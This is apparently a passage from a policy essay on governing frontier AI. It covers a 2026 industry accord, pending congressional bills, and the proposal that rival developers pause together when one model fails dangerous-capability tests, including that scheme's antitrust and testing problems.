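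The accord that the companies signed in September adds no such condition. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA agreed that developers should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an external auditor, and report to the board committee. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The accord sets no level of ability at which a company must act. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the terms similarly. The accord's main value for triggers is probably the external auditor. If all six companies appointed a good one, outsiders could learn for the first time how several developers' test results compare.

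Proposals in Congress would go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let officials stop a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so a developer would have little way of knowing beforehand what would lead them to do it. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, so a late or inconclusive assessment would keep the model off the market. Most company policies instead let a model go ahead unless somebody finds that it has crossed a threshold. Because the MONITOR Act's rule applies to release, it would do less about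 a model that a company uses only to build its successor.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would address the main objection to METR's position at Anthropic, and would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, similar to Amodei's legal speed limit. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028. At the current rate, developers would have released several more generations of models by then.

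Anthropic circulated its own draft. Mowshowitz describes it as a variation on the FRONTIER Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others, that would have displaced a large amount of state law. Calvin objected that it set an enormously high bar for the government to block a model. In October, Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the draft better. His November essay calls for the government to have the power to block both release and training. That reads like a change of position, and the bills the company supports will show whether it is one.

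### Could rivals hold each other to a pause?

A company that pauses alone may lose its lead, and a regulator may act late or not at all. Alaga and Schuett (2023), in *Coordinated Pausing*, propose that developers test their models for dangerous abilities and respond together when one fails. The developer of the failing model pauses certain research and development and notifies the others, who pause related work. The developers then study the dangerous ability and put safeguards in place, and they resume only when they have met agreed safety thresholds.

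Under this arrangement, a false trigger delays every participant, so more time is lost in total. But nobody falls behind another participant, and fear of falling behind was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its own commitment. The arrangement also spreads the benefit of good testing, since a company whose own tests missed a dangerous ability would learn about it from a competitor with a similar model.

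Under a shared scheme, a false alarm at one developer would stop all of them needlessly, and false alarms become more likely as more developers join, just as they do when one model is given more tests. The scheme therefore needs a quick way to check a positive result. One option is to pause everyone briefly and automatically while an independent team repeats the test, and to extend the pause only if the second result agrees.

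Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. Pausing could be voluntary, enforced only by public pressure. Developers could agree among themselves to pause. They could each agree to let the same auditor test their models, and to pause if any participant's model fails. Or the law could require the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett conclude that the scheme is promising but has to overcome several practical and legal obstacles, especially antitrust law.

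American antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise among the leading developers to hold back their best products looks a lot like such an agreement. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Court held that competitors cannot justify such a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous, and the argument for pausing together closely resembles that claim.

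A direct agreement among developers to pause carries the most antitrust risk. Using a shared auditor reduces that risk less than it might seem to, because courts can treat matching contracts with one middleman as a conspiracy among the companies. If each company decides entirely on its own to pause after a competitor publishes a bad result, there is no agreement to challenge, but no company is bound to pause. Only a legal requirement both binds developers and largely removes the antitrust risk. Without one, the Justice Department can issue a letter stating that it does not currently intend to challenge a plan, which would reassure companies but not prevent private lawsuits.

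Sharing information is easier for developers than agreeing to pause. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying new capabilities, which could support the notification step. The White House Accord also commits its signatories to meet regularly and establish standards. Neither agreement requires a company to pause when it receives a warning.

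Even willing participants might disagree about whether a pause was due, since two firms with equally capable models could reach opposite verdicts by using different tests. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4 scored above the mark on one virology task but far below it on a set of questions about biological weapons. A company that ran only the virology task would have triggered a pause for everyone, even though the questions alone would have cleared the model.

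Chance alone can produce the same disagreement. If two firms test identical models whose true ability is exactly at the trigger level, and each firm's measurement is as likely to be too high as too low, the firms will disagree half the time. If they also use different tests, prompts and amounts of effort, each can sincerely accuse the other of getting it wrong.

The scheme would also penalise careful testing. A developer that works hard to draw out a model's full ability is more likely to find something alarming and have to halt its own work and everyone else's, while one that tests lazily would seldom cause a pause. A company far behind might welcome a pause that stopped the leaders but left its own older models alone, so the rules would have to specify which work counts as related. Common tests run by one outside body would solve much of this, so the shared auditor is the most attractive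 version of the scheme, apart from its legal problems.

Participants would still need to know that the others had stopped. Inspecting each other's systems would expose trade secrets, but an evaluator inside each company could confirm that the paused work had stopped without revealing anything else. Anthropic has such evaluators, and the accord's call for an external auditor at every signatory is a first step toward having them at the other companies. The accord does not cover Chinese developers. In his second essay, Amodei applauds White House steps to set up an incident-reporting hotline with China. The hotline could one day carry a warning about a failed test, but it would not show whether anyone in either country had paused in response.
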